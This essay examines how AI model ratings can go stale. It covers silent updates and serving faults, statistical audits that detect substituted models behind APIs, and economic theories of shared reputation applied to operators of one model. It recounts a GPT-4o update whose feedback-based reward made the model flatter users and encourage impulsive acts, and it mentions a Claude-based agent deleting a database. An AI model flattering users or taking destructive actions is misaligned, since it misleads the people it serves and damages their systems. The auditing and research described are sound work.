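Customers look up a model's rating by its name, but the rating describes whatever ran under that name when people tested it. Arena's rule that the tested and released versions must match applies only at release. Afterwards, the developer can retrain the model, a fault can spoil its answers, or a reseller can pass requests to a cheaper model.

### An update that flattered its users

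OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the following year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out another update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

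In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

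Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured flattery. By Sunday the company could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

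Those users had little to check, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. OpenAI later conceded that its release notes gave too little detail. Someone who had saved GPT-4o's answers to a few fixed prompts, such as a request for an opinion on a bad business plan, could have repeated the prompts and compared the answers. A public rating might have misled users, because the trial users preferred the new version and a score based on their votes could have risen.

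### Faults in running Claude

Answers can also get worse when nobody has retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that ran Claude in August and September 2025.

On August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load caused more to be misrouted. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and users sent to one tended to stay on it. Two more faults appeared in late August. One put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. The other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

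Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic began deploying a fix for the misdirected requests on September 4, thirty days after they started. On September 12, it announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

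A customer could have compared hosts, because Amazon and Google also sold access to Sonnet 4. Misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. But for most of August the fault was too rare for a small comparison to catch. When it affected 0.8% of requests, someone who sent 200 independent requests had a 20% chance of never encountering it. A useful record would name the host as well as the version, because a bad mark against Sonnet 4 alone would have misinformed Google's customers, who were getting the model as intended.

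### Claude Code in spring 2026

The software around the model caused a similar episode in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes.

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | A notice in the product and a visible setting |
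| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and usage limits that ran out early |
| An instruction to keep messages short | April 16 | April 20 | Terser messages and worse code |

All three affected Claude Opus 4.6, but only inside Anthropic's own agent products. The model worked as before for companies that sent it requests directly through its programming interface (API), so a customer who tested it that way would have found nothing wrong. Only a test run inside Claude Code could have caught the decline. Even Anthropic's staff struggled to catch it, because they often did not use the public build and an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most of their sessions. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal tests before a broader set showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

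Anthropic announced inside the product that it had lowered the default effort, and most users kept the new default. The announcement let them choose a different setting, but users still complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent.

### Comparing samples of answers

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights on someone else's server, but they can compare the service's answers with answers from a source they trust. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference, which can be a copy of the model on the tester's own computer or the same service at an earlier date. Answers vary by chance even when the model is the same, so the tester checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from a single source do.

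Suppose that two answers from the reference have the same character in 30 of 100 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from each matches in only 20. The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third:

30 + 30 − 2 × 20 = 20.

If both sources ran the same model, the third figure would also be about 30 and the result would be about zero. The tester shuffles the answers between the two piles many times and recalculates each time to see how large a result chance could produce. If hardly any of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the sources differ.

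In simulations, the test detected a typical altered model 77% of the time using ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each. An endpoint is one provider's paid offering of one model. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

A provider can fail the test without committing fraud. Providers often compress a model's weights to save memory, and some may add a hidden watermark or get a setting wrong. The test detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between certain closely related models in the Llama family.

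*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider can make model substitution harder to detect. The provider can use a cheaper model for only some requests, or recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the real model. Asking a model for its name helps little, because the provider can instruct it to give a false one. Cai and colleagues also trained programs to distinguish a compressed model's writing from the original's, but the programs did no better than chance.

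### Watching for changes

Detecting that an endpoint has changed is cheaper than identifying which model it runs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible first words of its reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities means that something about the service has changed. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Almost all involved models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. Two providers the researchers contacted would not discuss the changes, and two others did not reply.

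The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no detected changes. At the average rate there would have been about six, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.3%, so OpenAI's fixed versions seem steadier than most. One of the endpoints was a version of GPT-4o with a date in its name. A company that needs consistent behaviour can request a dated version like this, an option that ChatGPT users did not have during the flattery episode.

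The method works only where the provider reveals probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace did. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement by looking for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. A tiny change in the weights is enough to make one word more likely. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts models. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, so anyone still using the old name got answers from a different model.

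Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, but they would not show why the service changed or whether it got better or worse.

### Audits of resellers

Some resellers charge for one model and apparently supply another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to leading models without saying where they get it. Many customers of these services are in countries where the models' developers do not sell access. The researchers found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three popular ones between September and December 2025.

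The researchers used a fingerprinting method that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial on six endpoints whose real models the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged a correctly labelled endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 correctly labelled endpoints on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain the eleven mismatches.

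The method may still misidentify the substitute. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that it identified as GLM-4-9B, a small free model. But their scores on a hard mathematics test were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5's, which is far too good for a model of that size. The endpoints probably differed from the real GPT-5 in some way, but they may not have been running GLM-4-9B.

A correct match does not guarantee quality either. All three resellers appeared to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was 84% on Google's own service and about 37% on theirs. The researchers suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning to save money, as a lower effort setting would.

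Paying more did not help customers avoid bad endpoints, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest link between price and quality. Reputation has little effect on these sellers. Fifteen of the 17 services had no identifiable company behind them, and four have closed. When their endpoints perform badly, the published results count against OpenAI or Google.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a reseller is replacing the advertised model on only some requests. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, and a test that allows for all these differences may miss a substitute. *API-TAIL* measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. A change of settings shifts this measure for all the answers together, so the test adjusts for that shift and counts the answers that remain very surprising. With 200 requests costing less than 16 cents, it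 wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. When a substitute handled a tenth of requests, the test usually detected it, while two older methods never did.

The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B. Under ordinary user settings, it detected the swap 69% of the time when an outside provider served the old release, and never when the developer's own platform did. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT and Claude.

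### How much of the old record should count?

When a model has changed, its old record still says something about the new version. Suppose the old version succeeded 980 times in 1,000 and the new one has succeeded 40 times in 50. Let w be the weight given to each old task. If every success rate seemed equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), the estimated success rate is

(1 + 40 + 980w) / (2 + 50 + 1,000w).

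This gives 97% if the old record counts in full (w = 1), 91% if it counts at one tenth and 79% if it is ignored.

Here the new results are a reason to give the old ones little weight. If the new version still succeeded 98% of the time, the chance of ten or more failures in 50 tasks would be about one in 20 million. Judging by the new results alone, its success rate is probably between 67% and 89%, so even the 91% estimate looks too high, unless the new tasks were harder.

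The right weight for the old record depends on how much versions usually differ. If a new version's success rate typically differs by d from the old rate p, the old record is worth roughly p(1 − p)/d² new tasks. For p = 0.98 and d = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, that is 100 tasks, so each of the 1,000 old tasks counts as one tenth of a new one.

| Typical difference between versions | What the old record is worth | Estimate after 40 successes in 50 | Estimate after 5 successes in 5 |
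|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 points | 1,000 tasks | 97% | 98% |
| 1.4 points | 100 tasks | 91% | 97% |
| 5 points | 8 tasks | 81% | 92% |
| No idea | Nothing | 79% | 86% |

The last column shows where inheritance is most useful. Five successes are little evidence by themselves, so a buyer who ignored the old record would underrate a new version that was as good as its predecessor.

### How alike are one developer's models?

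*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Having the same developer raised this agreement by only 2 percentage points on that set and by 7 on a second. Accuracy had a larger effect than a shared developer. On the first set, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models, regardless of developer.

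Other comparisons also find that models from the same family are somewhat more alike than models from different families. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that interpret images, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) also found more similarity within product lines, although it had only five lines to compare, with two models in each. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

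Closely related models can also disagree often. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) gave 50 cases to two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and they reached opposite decisions in 15. Two Llama models disagreed in 26. The models in each pair differed in size, so the results don't show how much a model changes from one release to the next.

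In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking them. Two Llama models, one probably built from the other, did so 97% of the time. Shared weights are therefore a better reason than a shared brand for a model to inherit a record. A lightly retrained model could keep much of its predecessor's record, while a model trained from scratch might deserve little more of it than a competitor of similar ability would.

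These studies measure whether models make the same mistakes, but a buyer also needs to know how often each version fails, since two versions can fail on the same kinds of task at very different rates. The weight in the formula depends on how much the rates change between versions. Measuring that change for misconduct means testing many successive versions in the same way. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this for rule-breaking, with 44 versions from six model families released between March 2025 and October 2026. Versions within a family differ in size as well as date, so a fall in rule-breaking from one to the next may come from a larger model rather than better training. The study reached every model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to other providers, so its results depend on those providers running the models they name.

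When a model is updated, its predecessor's record of conduct may deserve less weight than its record of competence. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's general tests even though its flattery got much worse, and in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment a small amount of unrelated training made a model break more rules. A new version could reasonably inherit its predecessor's record in mathematics but have to build a new one for honesty.

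### Resetting every record, or none

Configuration binding would require resetting the record after every change, which makes improvements expensive. Suppose an established version earns a profit of 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.95, and a reset halves the profit for five periods while customers gather new evidence. The reset then costs about 2.3 in present value. An improvement would have to permanently raise profit by more than 11% to be worth releasing, and a fix for a rare but dangerous fault may barely raise it. The rule would also penalize disclosure, because a developer would lose its record only if it announced the change.

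If records never reset, past success can hide a decline in performance after the model changes. Suppose a version that succeeds 80% of the time takes over a record of 1,000 tasks with a 98% success rate. The combined average would be expected to fall below 90% only after the new version had completed more than 800 tasks.

| Record the new version inherits | New tasks before the average falls below 90% | Failures by then |
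|---|---|---|
| 300,000 tasks | 240,000 | 48,000 |
| 1,000 tasks | 800 | 160 |
| At most 100 tasks | 80 | 16 |

The most popular models could rely on past results the longest, because they have the longest records. Limiting the number of inherited tasks solves most of this problem and still gives a new version some initial credit. If the developer restores an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, that version's own record should be restored too.

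The limit could also reward disclosure. A developer might keep 100 tasks' worth of its record if it announced a change, and none if outsiders caught it making one silently. Either way, complaints would carry over until new tests cleared them.

Such a penalty needs better evidence than one failed test. If an honest service takes a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. Requiring a second, independent failure in the same week would cut that to 12%. A second test would not help a provider whose unusual but legitimate settings fail every time, so that provider would need a chance to explain them.

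## Shared reputations: Tirole's theory and the case for pooling

A new model version inherits a reputation from earlier versions, and operators who run the same model share one. When an agent built on Claude deletes a database, customers may become warier of every agent built on Claude, including those whose operators gave them no way to delete anything. This is a *collective reputation*, a record shared by everyone under the same name because outsiders cannot fully tell them apart. Economists have studied such reputations among officials, workers, wine growers and manufacturers, and their models differ on whether sharing a name makes members more or less careful.

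### Tirole's model

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) built what was probably the first formal model of group reputation, to explain why some countries stay corrupt while similar ones do not. Customers in the model see each member's past conduct only some of the time. This assumption matters because members would have no reason to protect the group's name if customers saw none of their conduct, and customers would have no use for that name if they saw all of it.

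The group has three kinds of member. Honest members never cheat, dishonest members always cheat, and opportunists cheat when it pays. In each period every member meets a new customer, who offers either a sensitive job or a routine one. The sensitive job is worth more to the customer than the routine one if the member is honest, and less if the member cheats. Members leave at random, newcomers replace them, and customers can't tell how long any member has belonged.

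Let G be what an opportunist gains by cheating in one period, and let W be the extra income from a sensitive job. If a member has ever cheated, each later customer finds out with probability x. (Tirole also covers the case where x rises with the number of offences.) The discount factor δ accounts for the chance that the member leaves.

Opportunists who have cheated once may as well continue, because further cheating does not make exposure more likely. They gain G in every period, starting now. From the next period on, they also lose W with probability x. In present value, the gain is G/(1 − δ) and the expected loss is δxW/(1 − δ), so honesty pays if

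G < δxW.

Suppose a group has 20% honest members, 10% dishonest members and 70% opportunists. Members stay for ten periods on average, which lowers an ordinary discount factor of 0.95 to a δ of 0.855. A member gains 1.2 by cheating, a sensitive job pays 4 more than a routine one, and customers learn of past cheating half the time. Then δxW is 0.855 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.71, which exceeds the 1.2 gained by cheating, so opportunists stay honest.

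That calculation assumes a clean record earns a member sensitive work. Suppose that, compared with offering the routine job, a customer gains 1 by trusting an honest member and loses 3 by trusting a cheat. The customer will then trust only members who are at least 75% likely to behave honestly. If the opportunists are honest, the only cheats are the dishonest 10%, and 55% of those look clean because they are new or the customer has not heard about their cheating. A member who looks clean is then 94% likely to behave honestly.

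If the opportunists cheat, a member who looks clean is only 31% likely to behave. Customers therefore offer everyone routine work, so a clean record brings no reward and the opportunists have no reason to stop cheating.

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a clean-looking member will behave | 94% | 31% |
| Job the customer offers to a clean-looking member | Sensitive | Routine |
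| Opportunist's gain from cheating, in present value | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Opportunist's loss of sensitive work, in present value | 11.8 | 0 |

The same people, with the same payoffs, can therefore end up in either state. The good state also needs adequate records. In this example, if customers learned of past cheating less than 35% of the time, opportunists would cheat even in a group that everyone trusted.

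### How newcomers inherit distrust

Suppose the group is in the good state and, for one period only, cheating becomes so profitable that every opportunist does it. Afterwards everything returns to normal except the records. The opportunists who cheated keep cheating because their reputations are already damaged, and only a tenth of them leave each period.

The newcomers have done nothing wrong, but customers cannot distinguish them from older members who cheated without being caught. Even if every opportunistic newcomer behaved honestly, a member with a clean record would be only 42% likely to behave honestly in the first period after the shock, and that figure would not reach 75% until the ninth. An opportunist who arrives in the first period can gain 8.3 by cheating. The resulting loss of sensitive work would begin only in the ninth period, so its present value is at most 3.9. The newcomer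 therefore cheats, and later newcomers, who face at least as much suspicion, do the same. The group stays in the bad state long after everyone who took part in the original misconduct has left.

A short crackdown does not reverse this. If the authorities made cheating unprofitable for one period, newcomers would cheat again in the next, because trust would still take too long to return to be worth waiting for. In the example, the crackdown would have to last at least five periods before honesty could be worthwhile. Tirole presents this asymmetry as an example, not a general law.

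The published version, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996), has a different emphasis. The working paper starts with the two coexisting states and then shows how a shock can trap a group in the bad one. In the published abstract, Tirole attributes stereotypes to history "rather than" to multiple equilibria, and announces necessary and sufficient conditions for rebuilding a group's reputation. The model seems to have changed little, since MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Required Reading #6* (2008), written for students of the 1996 article, refers to the same numbered conditions for the two states.

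One of those questions is what an amnesty for past offences would do. In the example, it would give every opportunist a clean record to protect, so 90% of the group's members would have a reason to behave. Customers could then trust the group again at once, but only if they expected the opportunists to protect their records. Resetting a reputation after a change of model would work like an amnesty, and its effect would also depend on what customers expected.

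Inherited distrust also depends on customers not knowing who is new. A public registry like ERC-8004 shows when an owner registered each agent, which ought to help honest newcomers. But operators can whitewash a bad record by registering again under a new identity, so a recent date doesn't prove that an operator took no part in earlier misconduct.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, Levin (2009) lets the cost of working hard drift up and down at random and allows members to repair a bad record. Under his assumptions there is only one equilibrium, in which members work hard if the cost is below a threshold that rises with the group's reputation. A respected group can therefore keep its standards when the cost rises, while members of a distrusted group may not start to make an effort until the cost falls a long way. In Levin's example, a malpractice suit does a doctor great damage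 if patients think that only careless doctors get sued, and much less if they think most doctors do.

### When the group does the excluding

So far the customer has punished the cheat by withholding sensitive work. Tirole points out that this cannot work for cars, because a buyer does not know which worker or engineer was responsible for a fault. The buyer can judge only the brand, but the manufacturer can see who does bad work and dismiss them.

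In this second version, customers pay every member a price based on the group's average quality, and the group expels members it catches with a bad record. This example uses the same mix of members as before and assumes that the group catches half of those with a bad record each period. Good work is worth 10 to a customer and bad work 1, and good work takes an opportunist effort worth 5. Opportunists make that effort only if membership earns them more than 6.7 per period. They earn 9.8 in a well-regarded group, so the threat of expulsion works there, but only 6.2 in a badly regarded group, where they don't make the effort.

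A firm that has lost its reputation may be unable to recover it by dismissing only the workers it catches cheating. Tirole concludes that its only chance may be to dismiss everyone, including the honest workers, if it can afford to.

An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers is in a similar position to the car manufacturer. It can see how each operator's account uses the model and can close an account, while the public sees mostly the model's name. A developer that lets people download its weights has much less control. Even a developer that runs its own servers may see only part of what an agent does, as in the matplotlib case, where the operator switched between several providers. An operator who loses an account can also open another or move to a competitor's model.

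### Twenty operators and one name

The groups in Tirole's theory are so large that no single member's conduct noticeably affects the group's reputation. In a smaller group, a careless member bears part of the harm it does to the shared reputation, but this may not be enough to prevent *free-riding*, which means taking less care while the other members bear most of the reputational loss.

Suppose 20 operators share a name, and one of them can save 6 by skipping a safety check. The lapse costs the group 100 in lost business, split equally. The operator would save 6 and lose only 5, so it skips the check. If all 20 do the same, each saves 6 and loses 100. A single owner of all 20 businesses would compare the 6 saved on each check with the full loss of 100, and would do the check.

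With equal shares, operators skip the check when there are 17 or more of them. Unequal shares help a little, because an operator with a tenth of the business would lose 10 and would therefore do the check. Better individual records help more. With 20 operators, if just over 1% of the damage fell on the culprit alone and all 20 shared the rest, an operator would lose more by skipping the check than it saved. With 1,000 operators, about 6% would have to fall on the culprit. Individual records can therefore prevent this kind of lapse even when they are far from complete.

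### When a shared name makes firms more careful

Neeman, Öry and Yu (2017), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, found that sharing a name can also have the opposite effect. Their example is a limousine company with two drivers, which can show or hide the drivers' names beside customers' reviews. Only a competent driver can invest in improving the ride. Customers see the last two results and pay according to how likely they think their driver is to be competent.

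When drivers have separate records, a driver's record can become so good or so bad that one more ride barely changes what customers believe about them. Hiding the drivers' names keeps customers less certain, so each result continues to matter.

Neeman and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of industry. In the first, good work requires rare know-how, so one good result proves that whoever produced it is competent. In the second, the main task is quality control, and a competent firm that takes care never fails, so one failure proves that whoever caused it is incompetent. The table applies their model to two firms. In the table, a competent firm with rare know-how succeeds 90% of the time if it invests, and an incompetent firm in the quality-control industry succeeds half the time.

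| Situation | Belief that the firm is competent if its next result is good | If its next result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rare know-how, 80% of firms competent, last result good: separate names | 100% | 100% |
| The same, shared name | 94% | 71% |
| Quality control, 20% of firms competent, last result bad: separate names | 0% | 0% |
| The same, shared name | 14% | 6% |

With separate names, customers learn nothing from the next result in either situation. With a shared name, they know only that one of the two firms produced the earlier result, so they can still learn from the next one. Pooling therefore strengthens incentives for rare know-how when most firms are competent, and for quality control when few are. When those proportions are reversed, separate names work better.

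Patience weakens the case for pooling. Each result stays on the record for two periods. A shared name makes the next customer respond more to a firm's result, but later the partner's good results can support the name without any effort from the firm. Patient firms give more weight to that later period, so free-riding attracts them more. In the know-how example, with a discount factor of 0.5, a shared name can justify investments that cost about three quarters more than those separate names can justify. At 0.9, the difference is only about a quarter. If 99% of firms were competent, separate names would work better at any discount factor above about 0.73.

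In the know-how case with many competent firms, longer customer memories favour pooling, because a longer separate record can become more extreme. Adding more firms to the shared name works against pooling.

The quality-control result seems the weaker one. A competent firm that always takes care never fails, so under its own name it would reach the hopeless position in the table only after a lapse, whereas its partner's failures can put it there under a shared name. Neeman and colleagues also found that a competent firm in this situation would not want to share a name with an incompetent one. On its own, it can keep investing as long as its results are good, even if it would give up after a failure.

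### Being large enough to have a reputation

A small firm may also invest too little because customers rarely hear about it. In *The Economics of Collective Brands*, Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011) argue that a shared name such as Champagne gives customers many more results to judge by. In their model, able firms decide once whether to invest in quality, and customers then see one result from each firm. With a shared name, customers see only how many of the members' products were good.

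The effect of size depends on whether the group can monitor its members. Suppose that investing raises an able firm's success rate from 50% to 98%, while other firms always succeed 50% of the time. Suppose also that a good product is worth 1 to customers, who think half of all names belong to able firms that invest. The table shows the most an able firm would pay to invest.

| Firms under the name | Group expels members who do not invest | No monitoring |
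|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

With monitoring, a larger group is always better, because customers can recognise a good name more reliably. Without monitoring, adding a second member helps slightly, but in a group of ten, free-riding removes most of the incentive.

Fishman and colleagues cite several studies that fit their account. Castriota and Delmastro (2008) found that the reputation of Italian wine brands rose with the number of bottles produced and fell with the number of producers. Stanton and Thomas (2010) found that employers on an online job market paid more to inexperienced workers who belonged to a group with a shared name. These patterns could have other causes, because successful wine regions may produce more bottles and groups may choose better workers.

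Laboratory experiments can rule out such differences. Fishman and colleagues also describe one by Huck and Lünser, in which more sellers invested in quality when buyers saw the average record of all sellers than when buyers saw only their own seller's record. Quality fell as the number of sellers increased.

Kimbrough and Rubin (2015), in *Sustaining Group Reputation*, tested what a group needs to protect its reputation. Their subjects played a trust game, in which one player can entrust money to another, who may betray that trust. Partners changed at random, and each player knew only which group the other belonged to. In some versions, players could share information about how a group's members had behaved, and in some, members could punish others in their own group.

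Sharing information made past behaviour affect later trade, as in Tirole's model, with larger gains after good behaviour and smaller ones after bad. The threat of punishment by the group was enough on its own to discourage bad behaviour. Both results suggest that a shared reputation works best when someone inside the group can identify the culprit.

Fleckinger (2024) found that collective reputations can produce higher quality than individual ones, but that groups tend to break up unless members can pay each other.

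### Operators who share a developer's model

Operators who build agents on the same model resemble the members of Tirole's group. Some are careful regardless of cost, some are reckless, and many are careful when it is profitable. A customer can give an agent a sensitive job, such as managing a live database, or a routine one, such as drafting text. If careless operators damage the model's reputation, customers may offer all its operators only routine work, which gives even the careful ones less reason to pay for testing.

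Tirole's theory of free-riding does not fit the running copies of a model, because each member of a group in his theory decides whether to cheat, while the copies do not choose their effort separately. If one copy fails because of the weights they all share, customers are right to suspect every other copy. The theory does apply when the failure comes from an operator's decision, such as which passwords to leave accessible to the copy.

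*Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2021) comes closer to this situation. It includes a global player who works in every market and a different local player in each, as with a fast-food chain and its outlets. A product is good only if both players make an effort. Customers see imperfect signs of quality, and under a shared name they see only the total from all the markets.

Pooling these signs helps discipline the global player. Suppose careful work produces a bad sign 10% of the time and careless work 90% of the time. In a single market, customers who leave after one bad sign will wrongly punish careful work 10% of the time. With 100 markets, careful work produces about 10 bad signs, and a global player who neglects every market produces about 90. Customers who leave only after more than 20 bad signs will wrongly punish careful work less than 0.1% of the time. But a local player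 adds at most one bad sign to the total, so pooling gives it little reason to make an effort.

If the two sides divide revenue in proportion to their costs, free-riding cancels the entire benefit of the shared name. Nocke and Strausz found that giving the local players more than their proportional share recovers part of that benefit, but only if the players are patient enough and the number of markets stays below a limit. For AI, this suggests using the pooled record to discipline the developer and separate records to discipline the operators. Judging by the examples above, thousands of operators under a single model name are far too many for pooling to improve anyone's care, unless the developer monitors them.

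Neeman and colleagues' conditions make little difference here. The rare know-how in an AI agent belongs mainly to the developer, while the operator's contribution is closer to quality control. Pooling could help operators if most of them were thought to be careless, but the advantage shrinks as more operators share the name.

Unlike any group in these models, a developer can also alter or withdraw every copy at once. To start afresh, Tirole's firm has to dismiss its honest workers along with the dishonest ones, then find and train replacements. A developer can restore an earlier version within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the fault was in the weights, this removes every faulty copy immediately, so customers need not wait for them to be replaced one by one, as they would with a firm's workers. But customers must be able to verify the change, or they will go on suspecting the new version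 because it has the old name.

Replacing the model also doesn't change operators' configurations. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Opus 4.6 the day after the PocketOS deletion, the next model could still have accessed other operators' powerful tokens.

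## When one failure harms everyone under the same name: milk, cars, restaurants and chatbots

Models of shared reputations predict two effects, spillover and free-riding. Spillover is a change in how customers judge others after one party's conduct becomes known, and it appears in the sales of firms that did nothing wrong. Free-riding appears in how carefully firms work before anything has gone wrong. Spillover does not have to cause free-riding, because a firm may stand to lose so much from its own failure that it has every reason to be careful, even if innocent firms would suffer too.

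### Chinese milk after 2008

In September 2008 the public learned that Chinese producers had sold milk and infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk seem richer in protein. More than 50,000 children went to hospital. Government inspectors tested products from many dairies and, after the first round, named 22 firms whose products contained the chemical.

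The inspections divided exporters into firms with contaminated products, firms that inspectors had cleared and uninspected firms. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined the inspection reports with customs records to track each group's exports. The contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the national industry trend. The spillover on uncontaminated firms was 64% as large, which would be a fall of about 54% if the ratio compares percentage falls.

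Firms that had passed inspection did no better than uninspected firms. The estimates for firms that passed are imprecise, so passing may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not restore their business.

In the version they published in 2022, Bai and colleagues examine how the size of the spillover varied with the accuracy of customers' information, how much of the supply chain customers could observe, and whether the firm had exported before. In the working paper, they found smaller spillovers in countries where people knew more about which firms were involved. Chinese newspapers usually printed the full list of contaminated firms, while foreign ones usually did not, so foreign buyers often knew only that the bad milk was Chinese. New exporters suffered more than established ones, as one would expect if a firm's own record protects it from the group's reputation.

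The main uncertainty is how much of the spillover came from reputation. Several governments banned all Chinese dairy products, which stopped clean firms' sales regardless of what customers believed. Excluding the countries with bans lowers the contaminated firms' estimated loss only from 84% to about 78%. But that estimate compares contaminated firms with other dairy exporters, so it doesn't show how much the bans cost the clean firms.

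Some of the suspicion was also reasonable. Supply chains mattered most where dairies bought from many separate suppliers, and buyers who could not see where a dairy got its milk had reason to worry even about one that had not yet failed a test. Customers of AI agents are in a similar position when they cannot see which model an agent uses. If a fault lies in a model's weights, it is sensible to avoid every agent that might run on that model, although doing so also hurts operators who use a different model and cannot prove it.

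### German cars after Volkswagen's fraud

In September 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Other German car makers had their own factories and engineers, but they shared Volkswagen's association with German engineering.

*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) measured the scandal's effect on the other German makers in two ways. The first was a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in a group that the event should not have affected from the change in the group of interest. If sales by the other German makers had fallen by 10% while sales by makers from elsewhere had risen by 5%, for example, the method would attribute the 15-point difference to the scandal. The paper also estimated a model of demand, which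 uses prices and sales to infer how much buyers value each car.

They found that buyers valued the other German makers' cars $2,057 less on average, and that the spillover cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. Both figures can be right only if buyers switch brands very readily. On a car costing $50,000, a $2,057 loss in value is like a price rise of about 4%, so each 1% rise would have to cut sales by more than 8%. If buyers are less sensitive than that, either the loss of value was larger or the loss of sales was smaller.

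The comparison is also valid only if nothing else hurt German makers at the time. Some buyers may have turned against diesel engines, which other German makers also sold, without thinking worse of the firms. Others may have switched from Volkswagen to another German brand, which would hide part of the spillover in the raw sales figures. Buyers also could not be sure that Volkswagen was the only firm that had cheated.

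In both scandals, firms not proven to have done wrong lost a large share of their sales. Neither study measures whether firms had been less careful beforehand because they expected to share the blame.

### Company-owned and franchised restaurants

Researchers can look for free-riding directly in fast-food chains. A chain owns some of its outlets and licenses others to franchisees, who keep the profits from their own restaurants. Customers usually can't tell which is which. A dirty kitchen damages the whole chain's name, but the franchisee who runs it bears only the damage to their own outlet.

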